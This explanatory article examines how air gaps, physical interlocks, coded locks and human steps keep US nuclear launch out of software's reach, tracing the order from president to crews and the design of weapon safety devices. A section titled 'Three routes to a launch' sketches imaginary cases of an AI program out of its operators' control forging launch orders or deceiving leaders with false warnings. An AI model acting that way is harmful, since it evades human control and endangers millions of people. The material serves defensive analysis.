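# Air gaps and physical interlocks as a defence against AI access to nuclear launch

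## What does it mean to keep nuclear launch out of software's reach?

Nine countries have nuclear weapons. Each needs a way to fire them on a leader's order, and a way to stop anyone from firing them without one. The controls combine people, physical objects such as keys and sealed codes, and equipment isolated from outside computer networks. Keeping launch out of software's reach means arranging these controls so that at least one step requires a person to act by hand, and no computer program can complete a launch by itself, however much of the surrounding machinery it gets into.

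Most of these controls are older than the current worry about artificial intelligence (AI). Dumbacher recalls in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* that earlier reformers worried about rogue commanders and about mistakes in missile silos, on submarines and aboard bombers. AI is now a concern too because armed forces are adopting it quickly. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Shanahan, a United States lieutenant general, saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems or formal decision procedures. But he thought it likely that AI would enter those systems within a decade.

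### Authority, ability and the system between them

Launch authority is the right to order the use of nuclear weapons. In the United States it belongs to the president alone. The National Security Council put that rule in writing in 1948, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons*. The Congressional Research Service notes that neither Congress nor the military can overrule the president's order. Senior officers advise the president, then transmit and carry out the decision. General Mark Milley, then the president's chief military adviser, told Congress in 2021 that he was in the "chain of communication" for a launch but not in the chain of command.

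The technical ability to launch is separate from the authority to order a launch, and it belongs to missile, submarine and bomber crews rather than to a president. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, points out that every nuclear state must eventually give this ability to the people who operate the weapons, and that states differ mainly over when. Some leave assembled weapons in peacetime with officers who could use them at any moment, though they have no authority to. Others hand over the ability early in a crisis, as Arceneaux believes Russia and North Korea would. China, in his account, holds it back until late, and states that do so often store warheads apart from missiles. Most safeguards are meant to ensure that people who are able to launch do so only when someone with the authority to order it has given the order.

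An order has to cross that gap, and American officials use two terms for how it does. Nuclear command and control is the president's exercise of authority over nuclear operations. Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, is the wider system that makes this possible: the people, procedures, facilities, equipment and communications links that warn of attack, support the decision and carry the order. Shanahan calls the former the "ways" and the latter the "means". The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of the Pentagon's public handbook on nuclear matters, has a list of five functions for NC3:

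- **Situation monitoring.** Staff collect and assess information about friendly and hostile forces, including satellite and radar warnings of missile launches.
- **Planning.** Officers draw up and revise plans for using nuclear weapons.
- **Decision-making.** The president and senior advisers confer about whether to use the weapons, and which.
- **Force direction.** Commanders put the decision into effect, whether it is to launch, to stop or to disable weapons.
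- **Force management.** The armed services assign, train, deploy and maintain the forces.

A launch takes place under force direction, but a president decides whether to order one based on what situation monitoring has found. Cortino and Murphy (2026) observe in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* that the functions would overlap in a real crisis, with leaders short of time and trying to reconcile conflicting reports.

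The system is also very large. Cortino and Murphy count more than 250 components, which they sort into early warning systems, facilities, communication links and command posts. Some are satellites and some are ordinary telephone lines. The number is uncertain. The Congressional Research Service estimated 204 systems in the May edition of its *Defense Primer* (2025), but had raised its estimate to 250 by August, and the *Defense Primer* (2026) gives the same figure. The Pentagon is unlikely to have built 46 new systems in three months, so the definition of a system probably changed. Shanahan adds that a "staggering" number of other military networks and sensors feed into NC3, or could do so, without belonging to it. A government therefore cannot put launch beyond software's reach by unplugging a single machine. It has to decide which connections to cut and at which points a person must act.

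### Air gaps, interlocks and the human in the loop

An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a system and the outside. TechTarget's reference entry *air gap (air gapping)* describes the usual practice, in which the isolated computer has no cable or wireless link to other machines and people carry data across on a USB drive or similar device. A household example is a backup drive kept unplugged in a drawer. A virus that ruins the family laptop cannot reach the photographs on that drive, though it may do so the next time someone plugs the drive in.

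Specialists do not fully agree on what "air gap" means. *Definition of "Air Gapped"* (Josefowitz, 2022) is a reply to a colleague on an internet-security mailing list who proposed adding "or wirelessly" to a standard definition that mentioned only physical connections. NIST's *logical perimeter*, an entry in a US government glossary, instead uses "air gap" for the point at which an authorized person reliably reviews what comes out of a system. The two senses are related because, without a cable, someone has to carry the data, and much of the protection then depends on whether that person checks it.

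A physical interlock is a device that blocks an action until a separate physical condition holds. A microwave oven will not heat while its door is open, because a switch in the door cuts the power whatever the control panel is set to. In a nuclear force, the condition is usually a human action, such as turning a key or entering a code into a lock on the weapon.

A person is "in the loop" when a system cannot act until that person authorises it, as when a banking app prepares a payment and waits for the customer to approve it. A person is "on the loop" when the system acts by itself and the person can only step in to stop it, as with cruise control, which holds the car's speed unless the driver brakes. A person is "out of the loop" when the system acts without giving them a chance to intervene, as when an airbag inflates before the driver can react. In 2012 the Pentagon adopted a definition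 of the first arrangement for weapons, under which an operator must select and authorise specific targets. Most nuclear-armed states have endorsed human control in some form, but they have no common definition of how they may use AI in nuclear operations, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*.

The banking app also shows how a human in the loop differs from an interlock. Its approval button is software, so a program with full control of the phone could press it. An interlock moves the approval into hardware that the program cannot operate. An air gap limits what can get into a system but does not determine who approves the system's actions.

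### The always/never requirement

These barriers can weaken deterrence, because a nuclear force deters an enemy only if the enemy believes it will work. According to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a weapon must always detonate on its target when the president authorises it and never detonate in any other circumstances. Insiders call this the always/never rule. The political scientist Peter Feaver called it a dilemma. His colleague Scott Sagan wrote that the commands in charge of American weapons "have been asked to do the impossible", in a passage reproduced in the blog post *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*.

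Each lock added on the way to a launch makes a wrongful launch less likely but also makes a rightful one less certain. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rightful order gets past each lock 99 times in 100, with the failures caused by jammed switches, lost codes or absent crew members, and that a wrongful attempt gets past each lock one time in ten. If the locks fail independently, a rightful order gets past *n* locks in a row with probability 0.99ⁿ and a wrongful attempt with probability 0.1ⁿ. With one lock, these probabilities are 99 per cent and 10 per cent. With three locks, they are about 97 per cent and one in a thousand, and with five, about 95 per cent and one in a hundred thousand.

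Planners can recover the lost reliability by adding a second path for the order, but this also gives a wrongful attempt a second chance to succeed. With two parallel paths and one lock on each, a rightful order fails only when both paths fail, or once in ten thousand times, while a wrongful attempt succeeds 19 per cent of the time instead of 10. The US force has such extra paths. The Pentagon's handbook describes an aircraft, the E-6B, that can launch land-based missiles if the control centres on the ground are out of action.

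The weak part of this calculation is the assumption that the safeguards fail independently. A fire may disable several locks together, and one convincing false order might persuade everyone in the chain of command.

Officials put numbers on parts of both the "never" and the "always" requirements. On the "never" side, the Department of Defense requires that, before a weapon receives its enabling and arming signals, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation be no more than one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and no more than one in a million in a credible accident. On the "always" side, the Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (2026) reports that US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, tests how likely crews are to receive a valid emergency action message (the short coded message that carries a launch order) and do everything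 it requires. The detonation limits concern accidental detonation. It is hard to see how anyone could calculate a comparable figure for a deliberate attempt, because an intelligent opponent looks for the weakest lock instead of acting at random.

Arceneaux describes the same trade-off in political terms. A leader who fears a surprise attack can authorize lower commanders in advance to use the weapons, which saves time but removes layers of approval. A leader who fears a rogue officer can add layers, but this slows the response, and an enemy might destroy the force before it fires. The same pressure works against isolating command systems from networks. The Department of Defense wants modern command systems to run on internet-like networks so that leaders keep reliable support in a war, and it accepts that this can bring new vulnerabilities.

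The always/never requirement also doesn't cover whether an order is well-founded. Davis (2019), a former senior Pentagon official, argued in *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?* that a modernised system should put more weight on avoiding "ill-informed or unwise employment" of nuclear weapons, as well as on control and on preventing accidents. If a president ordered a strike because of a false report, the order would still be valid. The weapons would work when ordered and would not have worked otherwise, so the system would meet both halves of the requirement and still cause a catastrophe.

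### Three routes to a launch

AI could contribute to a nuclear launch by intrusion, by deception or by delegation. The scenarios below are imaginary.

In an **intrusion**, an AI program that is working for a hostile government or is out of its operators' control breaks into a network that carries orders to missile crews. It sends a message that the receiving equipment accepts as genuine, and missiles launch from their silos without a presidential order.

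This would give the ability to launch without the authority to do so, which would plainly breach "never". Congress was concerned about such dangers when, in its defence act for 2022, it directed the Pentagon to commission an independent review of cyber and other risks that could lead to unauthorised or inadvertent use of nuclear weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service.

**Deception** means misleading the people in charge. For example, during a border war, an AI-assisted warning system wrongly reports missiles in flight. Minutes later, the president sees a forged video of an enemy leader announcing a nuclear strike. The president believes both and orders retaliation, and the crews check the order, find it valid and carry it out.

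In this case, someone with real authority acts on false information. Dumbacher regards inaccurate information entering the intelligence or command system as the key AI risk to nuclear forces. Shanahan worries about forged recordings too, and about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgement or contrary evidence. He expects this bias to be worse under the stress of a crisis. The deceiver could be a machine with its own aims or a foreign intelligence service with good tools, and in the case of the faulty warning there may be no deceiver.

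**Delegation** means that a state gives a machine the decision to launch. For example, a government that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack might install software that orders retaliation if sensors detect nuclear explosions and the capital stops responding. An earthquake and a communications failure could together produce that pattern and cause the software to order a launch.

If a government itself moves launch authority into software, a launch by that software is formally authorised and involves no break-in or deception. Shanahan counts automated launch authority among the gravest risks of AI in nuclear forces but thinks it is relatively easy to prohibit. Dumbacher notes that US policy already rules it out.

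These routes can overlap. Cortino and Murphy warn that AI could disrupt either orders or sensor data, and an intruder who corrupts sensor data is using a break-in to deceive. The routes are still worth separating, because an air gap acts on connections, an interlock acts on the final physical step, and neither obviously affects what a president believes or what a government chooses to build. The defence therefore has to be tested against each route separately.

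## How does an order to launch become a launch?

A United States president who decides to use nuclear weapons has to give the order to a command centre, because no switch in the White House connects to a missile. Officers there write a short coded message, and crews at the weapons check the message and act on it by hand. At each handover, a person could stop a wrongful launch or unknowingly pass on the order for one.

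### The president's part

A military aide stays close to the president at all times, carrying a leather briefcase known as the football, which weighs about 40 pounds. It holds the "black book" of strike plans, not a launch button, as many people believe. "There is no big red button," a missile-crew instructor told Wiese in *The myth of the big red button*, an article from an Air Force press office. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the black book was a heavy set of war plans until Jimmy Carter complained that nobody could use it quickly. Planners then cut it down to a list that a former aide compared to a breakfast menu.

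Accounts differ on whether the case also contains communications equipment. The Federation and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Whose Finger Is on the Button?* (2017) say that it does. Bruce Blair's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* says that it does not. Blair was a missile launch officer who became a researcher at Princeton, and other writers on the launch procedure rely on him heavily. With or without this equipment, the president can only choose a plan and tell a command centre about it.

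The president's sole authority is older than the written rule of 1948. Wellerstein (2019), in *NC3 Decision Making*, dates it in practice to 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, when Harry Truman forbade further atomic bombings without his explicit approval. Wellerstein sets out the case for keeping it, which is that one person can decide within minutes and that requiring several approvals might tempt an enemy to eliminate one of the approvers. The Union of Concerned Scientists replies that few situations call for an immediate decision and that in most there would be time to involve other people.

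Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told the Federation that if a president called out of the blue to order a nuclear strike, officers would ask for more information and bring in advisers. According to Blair, the order normally goes from the Pentagon straight to the crews, so senior commanders would see it at the same moment as the crews and would almost certainly be too late to stop it. The two accounts are compatible, because Kehler describes what happens before the Pentagon sends the order and Blair describes what happens afterwards. If both are right, restraint on the president depends on a few officers in one command centre and the advisers they manage to reach.

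The defence secretary's role is unclear. *The Finger on the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019) quotes a Pentagon official who testified in 2017 that the chain of command runs from the president through the secretary. It also quotes William Perry, a former secretary, who said that an order can bypass the secretary and that the secretary has no power to stop it. Wellerstein leans towards Perry's version and notes that the 1986 law on the chain of command lets the president change the chain.

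### From a warning to a decision

Planners designed the procedure to respond to a surprise Soviet attack, and its timings still reflect that. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) gives a timeline for a Russian attack, counted from the moment the missiles take off. Within a minute, a satellite detects the heat of their engines. By minute four, warning teams at Strategic Command and at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian warning command, must report no, medium or high confidence in the threat. If confidence is medium or high, officers call the president and whichever advisers they can reach. The head of Strategic Command then takes about a minute to brief the president on the threat, the options and the likely civilian deaths.

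Ground radars pick up the missiles between minutes 10 and 15, while the president is deliberating. They provide a useful check on the satellite warning because satellites detect heat and radars detect reflected radio waves, so a fault in one should not appear in the other. But the Federation warns that a president in a hurry may decide before the radar result arrives. In Blair's timeline, the president announces a choice at about minute 17, and Russian warheads begin to explode 10 minutes later.

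That leaves about seven minutes to deliberate. Blair's earlier article gives six minutes or less, and the Congressional Research Service cites estimates of under ten. In its defence act for 2019, Congress ordered a study of ways to give the president more time. Chambers, Warden and colleagues, who carried out the study, trace concern about the short time to the possibility of a launch on a false warning or a miscalculation under pressure to respond quickly.

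The president may also have to decide with few or no advisers on the call. Officials first hold an emergency conference to work out what is happening, and this becomes a formal "decision conference" once the president wants to discuss strikes. According to Blair, key advisers often did not get word in time during exercises and real alerts in the decade before 2018, and sometimes none of them joined, leaving the president alone on the line with the head of Strategic Command.

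### The order and its codes

The president next has to prove their identity. An officer at the Pentagon's command centre issues a challenge, and the president answers with a code from a plastic card, the "biscuit". The National Security Agency reportedly generates a new code every day. These codes, often called "the nuclear codes", only confirm that the speaker is the president and do not unlock any weapon. The card can also go missing. After a gunman shot Ronald Reagan in 1981, hospital staff threw away his clothes with the card in a pocket, and the FBI recovered it from a bin.

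Officers in the command centre then turn the president's choice into an emergency action message and broadcast it to the crews. The message, reportedly about 150 characters long, gives the strike plan, the time of launch and two kinds of code. Lewis and Tertrais describe an authenticating code, which certifies that the order is legitimate, and an enabling code, which the crew needs to unlock missiles and warheads. Strategic Command or a command aircraft can send the message if an attack has destroyed the Pentagon.

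Each crew keeps an authenticator, a code that officials print and seal in advance, in a locked safe. To check the order, the crew opens the authenticator and compares its code with the one in the message. If they match, the crew treats the order as valid. This step is deliberately simple, and people can do it by eye.

### Land-based missiles

Two officers staff each underground launch control centre. Airman (2013), an Air Force magazine, describes an eight-ton blast door at the foot of the lift and a second blast door behind it. The missiles are several miles away, and each centre controls ten of them, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2015). Five centres and their 50 missiles make up a squadron.

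After checking the order, the officers enter the number of the strike plan, which gives the missiles their targets. In peacetime the missiles point at the open ocean. The officers then unlock the missiles with the code from the message, a step that one of Wiese's interviewees compares to cocking a pistol. Finally, they turn the keys. According to the National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday*, officers at Delta One, a Cold War control centre that is now a historic site, took two keys from a small red safe and turned them in switches 12 feet apart, too far for one person to reach both. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Launching Missiles* gives the same distance.

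The Air Force refitted its control centres in the mid-1990s, and the two officers now sit side by side. Wiese describes a key and three switches that they must turn at the same time, presumably because one person couldn't turn all four. Both the old layout and the new one enforce the two-person rule, which requires that no one carry out a critical step alone. Lewis and Tertrais point out that the phrase can also mean that a second official must verify a step, or that separate orders for launchers and warheads travel down two chains of command. Blair notes that in the United States the rule applies to everyone except the president.

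A correct key turn sends a "launch vote", which can go to any number of missiles in the squadron, according to a caption in the U.S. Air Force's *Mighty Ninety demonstrates weapon system reliability*. A launch also needs a second vote from another control centre or an aircraft, so one rogue crew cannot launch a missile alone. Because two votes out of five are enough, the Federation calculates that six of a squadron's ten officers could refuse and the missiles would still launch. If one centre tries to block an authorised launch, other centres can override it.

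Voting avoids part of the always/never trade-off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each crew carries out a rightful order 90 per cent of the time and casts a wrongful vote 1 per cent of the time. If one crew could launch its own missiles alone, those would also be the chances of a rightful and a wrongful launch. If a launch needs two votes from five crews who act independently, the chances become:

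- **Rightful launch:** 1 − 0.1⁵ − 5(0.9)(0.1⁴), or about 99.95 per cent.
- **Wrongful launch:** 1 − 0.99⁵ − 5(0.01)(0.99⁴), or about 0.1 per cent.

Both figures improve, though a false order that convinced all five crews at once would undo most of the gain.

The table below breaks a land-based launch into steps and shows what each step needs. A physical object is something a person has to handle, and a computer counts only where it does more than carry a call or signal.

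| Step | Person | Physical object | Computer | Radio or other link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sensors detect missiles and warning teams assess the threat | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Officers connect the president with advisers | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| 3. The president chooses a plan | Yes | Book of plans | No | No |
| 4. The president proves their identity | Yes | Code card | No | Yes |
| 5. The command centre writes and sends the order | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
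| 6. Each crew checks the order against its sealed authenticator | Yes | Safe and sealed code | No | Yes, to receive the order |
| 7. The crew enters the plan and the unlock code | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, to reach the silos |
| 8. Two officers turn their key and switches together | Yes | Key and switches | No | Yes, to send the vote |
| 9. A second crew does the same | Yes | Key and switches | No | Yes, to send the vote |
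| 10. The silo opens and the missile fires | No | No | Yes | No |

People take part in every step except the last, and in five of the ten steps they handle a physical object. A program that controlled every computer in the table still could not turn a key. But the people who turn the keys act on messages that arrive over the links, and in a retaliation the president acts on data from the sensors and computers in step 1.

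The table omits the airborne backup, the E-6B, which sends launch signals by radio. A launch from the aircraft does not use the keys underground, so the controls on board matter just as much.

Blair estimates that a crew that receives the order could finish its checklist in a little more than a minute, and the Federation says that missiles could leave within two minutes of the order's arrival. Nobody can recall or disarm the missiles after launch.

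### Submarines

A submarine carries its crew and missiles in one hull, so a launch requires several people aboard to act together instead of a vote between distant control centres. The Federation reports that the captain and the executive officer open a safe to get the "fire-control" key, and that a launch takes four people: the captain, the navigation officer, the missile officer and the launch control officer. That list omits the executive officer, who helps to open the safe, so the public description is probably incomplete.

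The crew also needs a code from outside. Until 1997, when the Pentagon finished fitting a coded control device to all its submarine missiles, some submarine crews were still technically able to launch if they lost contact with their commanders. Blair dates the equivalent locks to 1970 for bombers and 1977 for land-based missiles.

Most accounts put a submarine launch about 15 minutes after the order. Blair estimates roughly 18 to 23 minutes from the president's decision, after which each submarine would fire a missile every 15 seconds. He also says that if an order arrived without any earlier rise in alert, the submarine would surface to confirm it. Surfacing would take time and expose the submarine, but it would give the crew a check that doesn't depend only on matching codes.

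### Bombers

Bombers are by far the slowest of the three forces. In peacetime they carry no nuclear weapons, and according to Blair ground crews need 12 to 24 hours to load them from nearby bunkers. Once loaded, a bomber needs about eight hours to reach the edge of enemy territory, where it can fire cruise missiles or fly on and drop bombs. Like the other crews, the bomber crew has to authenticate the order with codes it holds.

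The delay is a safeguard because no message, real or forged, can make an unloaded bomber drop a nuclear weapon until many people have spent hours moving weapons by hand. The flight then gives commanders more hours to discover a mistake and call the aircraft back. But bombers on their runways are easy to destroy in a surprise attack, so in a crisis the Air Force would load them, and much of the delay would disappear.

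### How far can the published accounts be trusted?

The accounts agree on the order of the steps, but they are less independent than they look. Blair served in a launch control centre from 1972 to 1974 (Jacobson, 2018, *Q&A*). He died in July 2020, according to an editor's note to *Right of Launch* (Blair, Philippe and Weiner, 2020), so his descriptions stop there. The Federation's 2025 account takes several timings from him, and takes its description of the missile crews' voting from a 2017 news graphic. Its new evidence, from interviews with Kehler and another former official, mainly concerns planning and the president's conference.

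Some of the sources' claims also conflict directly. In 2018 Blair wrote that as many as 400 land-based missiles could be gone less than five minutes after the president's order, but in his 2019 timeline the first leave after about five minutes and the last after about ten. An officer quoted by Wiese says the president receives codes to enable and launch missiles, but Blair and the Federation both say the president's code only proves identity. Cortino and Murphy report that one of the four E-4B command aircraft is always in the air, while the Federation says one is always ready to take off within minutes.

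The Congressional Research Service noted in January 2026 that the Pentagon was replacing many parts of the system, so some details may already be out of date. The sequence of steps is more certain than the exact timings or the contents of the briefcase.

### What a crew can check

A crew can establish that an order is valid, meaning that its codes match the sealed ones in the safe, but not who composed it. Blair writes that when the codes match, crews assume that the order came from the president, even though the command centres alone hold all the codes it contains. The president's own code goes no further than the command centre. A matching message therefore shows only that it came from someone, or something, able to use the command centre's codes.

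Mistakes can also start above the crew. Blair said he knew of an exercise in which Strategic Command accidentally retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one. He gave no date and didn't say whether the order's codes would have passed a crew's check.

The crew also does not know the reasons for an order. The officers underground do not see the satellite data or hear the president's briefing, and the message includes no explanation. Military lawyers review strike plans in advance, but a crew cannot judge whether the circumstances that would justify a plan exist.

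Guarding the codes therefore matters as much as guarding the keys. A thief with a launch key would still need a second officer, a second crew and an unlock code, but someone with access to the command centre's codes could produce an order that honest crews would carry out. Part of the protection comes from the Personnel Reliability Program, which monitors the mental, physical and personal fitness of everyone with access to nuclear weapons. The program was designed to catch unreliable people and does not check the computers that handle the codes.

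Legal and security scholars Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman have proposed adding people higher up the chain of command. The defence secretary would confirm that an order for first use came from the president, and the attorney general would certify that it was legal. Blair thought this one of the strongest proposals for adding people to the chain, partly because of the growing danger that intruders could forge a president's commands and the codes that authenticate them. But the plan covers only first use, so an order given under apparent attack, when the president has the least time to think, would go out without either check.

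## What stops a weapon from working without a human act?

The crew holds the launch keys and sealed codes, which work outside the weapon. The weapon and its launcher also have built-in devices. Coded locks prevent unauthorized people from arming the weapon, and safety devices prevent it from exploding in a fire, a crash or an electrical fault. Both require something that a person has to supply, but the locks must withstand deliberate attempts to open them.

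### Locks for the weapons in Europe

By 1960 the United States had sent nuclear weapons to bases in Europe, some for its own forces and some for allies in NATO, the Western military alliance. American personnel kept custody of the allies' weapons, but on some bases their control was very weak. One account of an inspection, vague on the details, describes an aircraft on a runway in Germany or Turkey, loaded with working nuclear weapons, with a foreign pilot in the cockpit. The only American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. He told the visitors he would shoot the pilot if the pilot tried to take off without permission, and Harold Agnew, a weapons physicist in the party, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

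The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the nuclear programme for Congress, had asked Agnew and another consultant, John Foster, to study a remedy called a permissive link. After touring NATO bases, a subcommittee recommended electronic devices to improve custody and command. Two fears appear in declassified papers from the period at the National Security Archive: "an ally seizing a weapon" and "a psychotic attempt to fire one". President Kennedy also wondered whether the custody arrangements were legal. He and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending weapons to the allies until plans for the locks were under way.

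On 6 June 1962, Kennedy issued the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (NSAM 160, 1962), which committed the government to buying locks for every nuclear weapon already with NATO commands or on its way to them. The order covered American forces as well as allied ones, so it treated American crews as a risk too. The administration asked Congress for $23.3 million to develop and produce the locks. The Joint Committee supported Kennedy's decision but worried that the government might fit locks to all its weapon systems before anyone had experience of using them. In March 1963 the project received the highest national priority, according to the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963).

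### How a permissive action link works

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock built into a nuclear weapon. According to the U.S. Air Force, it prevents anyone from arming or firing the weapon until someone enters an authorised code. In principle, the weapon cannot arm until electrical power reaches certain parts, and the lock keeps the circuit to those parts broken until it receives the right code. The people guarding the weapon do not normally hold the code. In the original plan, they would learn it only when their superiors authorised firing.

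The first PALs were three-digit combination locks. A later four-digit version let two people each hold half the combination, which built the two-person rule into the lock. Electronic types followed, with codes of six and eventually 12 digits. Later PALs also disable the weapon after too many wrong codes. On the more advanced types, tampering with the lock also disables the weapon, which then has to go back to the factory before it can work again.

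The limit on attempts matters as much as the length of the code. If a lock allows *k* different guesses at a code of *n* digits, the chance that a guesser succeeds is *k*/10ⁿ. If, for illustration, a lock allows five attempts, the chance is one in 2,000 for a four-digit code, one in 200,000 for six digits and one in 200 billion for 12. Without a limit, a patient guesser would eventually find a code of any of these lengths.

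Many officers resisted PALs, because a locked weapon is useless if the code doesn't arrive. In the early 1960s a government task force also feared that command posts and communications in Europe were so vulnerable that an attack could destroy the weapons there before anyone could authorise their use. The armed services eventually accepted the locks, partly because they could then scatter the weapons in a crisis to make them harder to destroy, without giving up control over them. The locks therefore helped with both the "always" and "never" halves of the always/never requirement.

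A permissive action link (PAL), like a missile crew, can check a code but not who sent it or why. Its protection also largely ends once commanders release the code. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, an article on limited nuclear strikes, points out that American safeguards concentrate on the period before a president authorises nuclear use. After a first limited strike, the danger of an unauthorised launch would be greater, just when leaders most needed to control what happened next.

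### Weapons without a PAL

The Pentagon uses a broader term, "use control", for all measures that permit authorised use and "prevent or delay" unauthorised use. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996), a chapter of a safety manual, allows these measures to be in the warhead or elsewhere in the weapon system. A PAL is in the warhead or bomb. A coded switch outside it, on the missile or aircraft, blocks the weapon's launch or release.

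Submarine missiles had no PALs. The Navy could argue that nobody was likely to capture a warhead at sea, that no foreign crew had custody of one, and that sending a code to a submerged submarine was difficult. Until the 1990s, when the Pentagon added the coded control device described earlier, the Navy relied on procedures that involved much of the crew.

The Pentagon also treated Minuteman, the main American land-based missile, separately. In August 1963 it postponed a decision on PALs for Minuteman until a feasibility study was ready (Department of Defense, *Permissive link for Minuteman*, 1963). The coded control that Minuteman eventually received blocked the launch of the missile.

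Bombers use both kinds of device. When B-1 bombers stood on alert, ground crews unlocked the PALs before take-off, and a separate coded switch then prevented the crew from using the weapons until an authorisation code arrived.

Even in Europe, the locks were installed slowly. Some were in place by the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, but not on the American Jupiter missiles in Turkey. Kennedy had the Joint Chiefs of Staff order the American commander there to destroy the missiles rather than let anyone fire them without presidential permission. In 1974, during an armed conflict between two NATO members, presumably Greece and Turkey, the defence secretary learned that many short-range weapons still had no PAL. Fitting the rest took two more years. In 1981, about half the American weapons in Europe still had mechanical rather than electronic locks.

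### Preventing an accidental explosion

A permissive action link (PAL) would not necessarily prevent a detonation in a plane crash. On 24 January 1961 a B-52 carrying two nuclear bombs broke apart over Goldsboro, North Carolina. One bomb came down under its parachute, and the breakup and fall damaged or activated three of its four safety mechanisms. It did not detonate because a single switch was set to "safe".

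The accident exposed a weakness in sensors that detect a weapon's journey to its target. A bomb that falls from a disintegrating aircraft moves in much the same way as one dropped on purpose, so a sensor alone cannot distinguish the two. Later tests on cables and circuit boards showed that ordinary parts behaved unpredictably in accident conditions and could pass electricity where it was not supposed to go. Engineers concluded that they could rely on a part for safety only if they had designed it to survive accidents.

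The official limit for accidents goes back to a 1968 letter from Carl Walske, a Pentagon official, according to Cooper (2002), in *Mathematical Aspects of Unique Signal Assessment*. Cooper wrote it at Sandia National Laboratories, which engineers much of an American nuclear weapon apart from its nuclear core. The Department of Defense adds a third limit, for the chemical explosive, to the two given earlier:

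| Situation | Highest permitted chance |
|---|---|
| Normal conditions, before the weapon receives its enabling and arming signals | One premature nuclear detonation in a billion weapon lifetimes |
| A credible accident, before the weapon receives its enabling signals | One premature nuclear detonation in a million accidents |
| The chemical explosive goes off at a single point | One chance in a million of a nuclear yield above that of four pounds of TNT |

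Normal conditions include temperature swings and a container dropped two inches. Accidents include crashes, lightning, fires aboard ship and bullet strikes. The billion-to-one limit applies to each weapon, so the risk across a whole stockpile is higher. If a stockpile held 4,000 weapons, all exactly at the limit, the chance that at least one would detonate prematurely in normal conditions during its lifetime would be about four in a million.

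Such figures are design targets. Engineers support them with calculations and tests of parts, because confirming them directly would require crashing a million aircraft. Cooper also notes that "credible" is imprecise, so the accident limit has no exact mathematical meaning.

### Strong links, weak links and flight sensors

To meet these limits, engineers seal the parts essential for a detonation behind a barrier that normally keeps electricity out. Electricity can enter only through strong links, which are switches that block it until they receive one particular signal. These switches have to withstand shock, heat and high voltage.

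No barrier survives everything, so the weapon also contains weak links. A weak link is a part that the weapon needs to detonate and that engineers have designed to fail early in an accident. One example is a capacitor, which stores electric charge, made with materials that melt at a fairly low temperature. In a fierce fire, the weak link should fail before the strong link does, so that the weapon can no longer detonate by the time the barrier gives way.

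Sandia's engineers decided that no single device could meet the one-in-a-million limit for accidents. They chose to use two independent safety subsystems, each with its own strong link and each well under a one-in-a-thousand chance of failure. Multiplying the two chances gives one in a million:

10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶

Cooper warns that the multiplication is valid only if the subsystems are independent. If whatever defeats one of them also defeats the other one time in 100, the chance of losing both is 10⁻³ × 10⁻², or one in 100,000, which is ten times the limit. The two strong links therefore respond to different signals, and engineers avoid patterns that share long stretches.

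One strong link operates only after a signal of human intent, and the other only after sensors detect real flight. In a long-range missile, the sensors detect the sequence of going up through the atmosphere, travelling through space and coming down again. A warhead in a bunker or on a lorry never goes through that sequence, so the flight sensor gives good protection against accidents on the ground. It does not protect against an unauthorised launch, because the missile follows the same kind of path as in an authorised one.

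### The unique signal

The signal of human intent has to be something that a damaged aircraft or missile would not produce by itself. A steady voltage would be a poor choice, since a crushed cable could supply one. Sandia began developing the unique signal for this purpose in the early 1970s. *The Unique Signal Concept for Detonation Safety in Nuclear Weapons* (Spray and Cooper, 1993) describes it as a sequence of 24 events, each of which is one of two kinds, such as a long or a short pulse.

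The sequence of events is like a maze in which each event is a choice between two directions and nobody can turn back. The strong link compares each incoming event with a pattern that is typically cut into steel teeth. If the event matches, the mechanism moves on one place and waits. A wrong event locks the mechanism in a safe position, and modern strong links allow only one try.

If each event were equally likely to be of either kind, like a series of coin tosses, the chance of producing the whole pattern would be:

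(1/2)²⁴ = 1/16,777,216

If two kinds of event are equally likely, the chance that 24 random events match a given pattern is about one in 17 million. But accidents don't always produce both kinds equally often or independently. A broken circuit might produce far more long pulses than short ones, or repeat itself. Spray and Cooper give the example of a badly chosen pattern, with 23 events of one kind followed by one of the other. It is as hard to match as any other pattern when both kinds are equally likely, but if a fault produces the common kind 23 times in 24, the chance of a match rises to (23/24)²³ × (1/24), or about one in 64.

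The remedy is to use 12 events of each kind. If a fault produces one kind with probability *p*, independently each time, it matches the pattern with probability *p*¹²(1 − *p*)¹². This probability is highest when *p* is one half, where it equals (1/4)¹², again one in 17 million, so any bias in the fault now makes a match less likely.

This proof assumes that each event is independent of the last. A loose wire swinging between two contacts would break that assumption and could reproduce a simple alternating pattern almost perfectly. Designers therefore reject patterns that alternate, repeat or mirror themselves, and try to make each event reach the strong link separately. Even so, Cooper argues that engineers cannot claim a probability as low as one in 17 million for a real accident. Some dependence between events may remain. A crash might also damage the strong link itself, which a longer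 pattern would not prevent.

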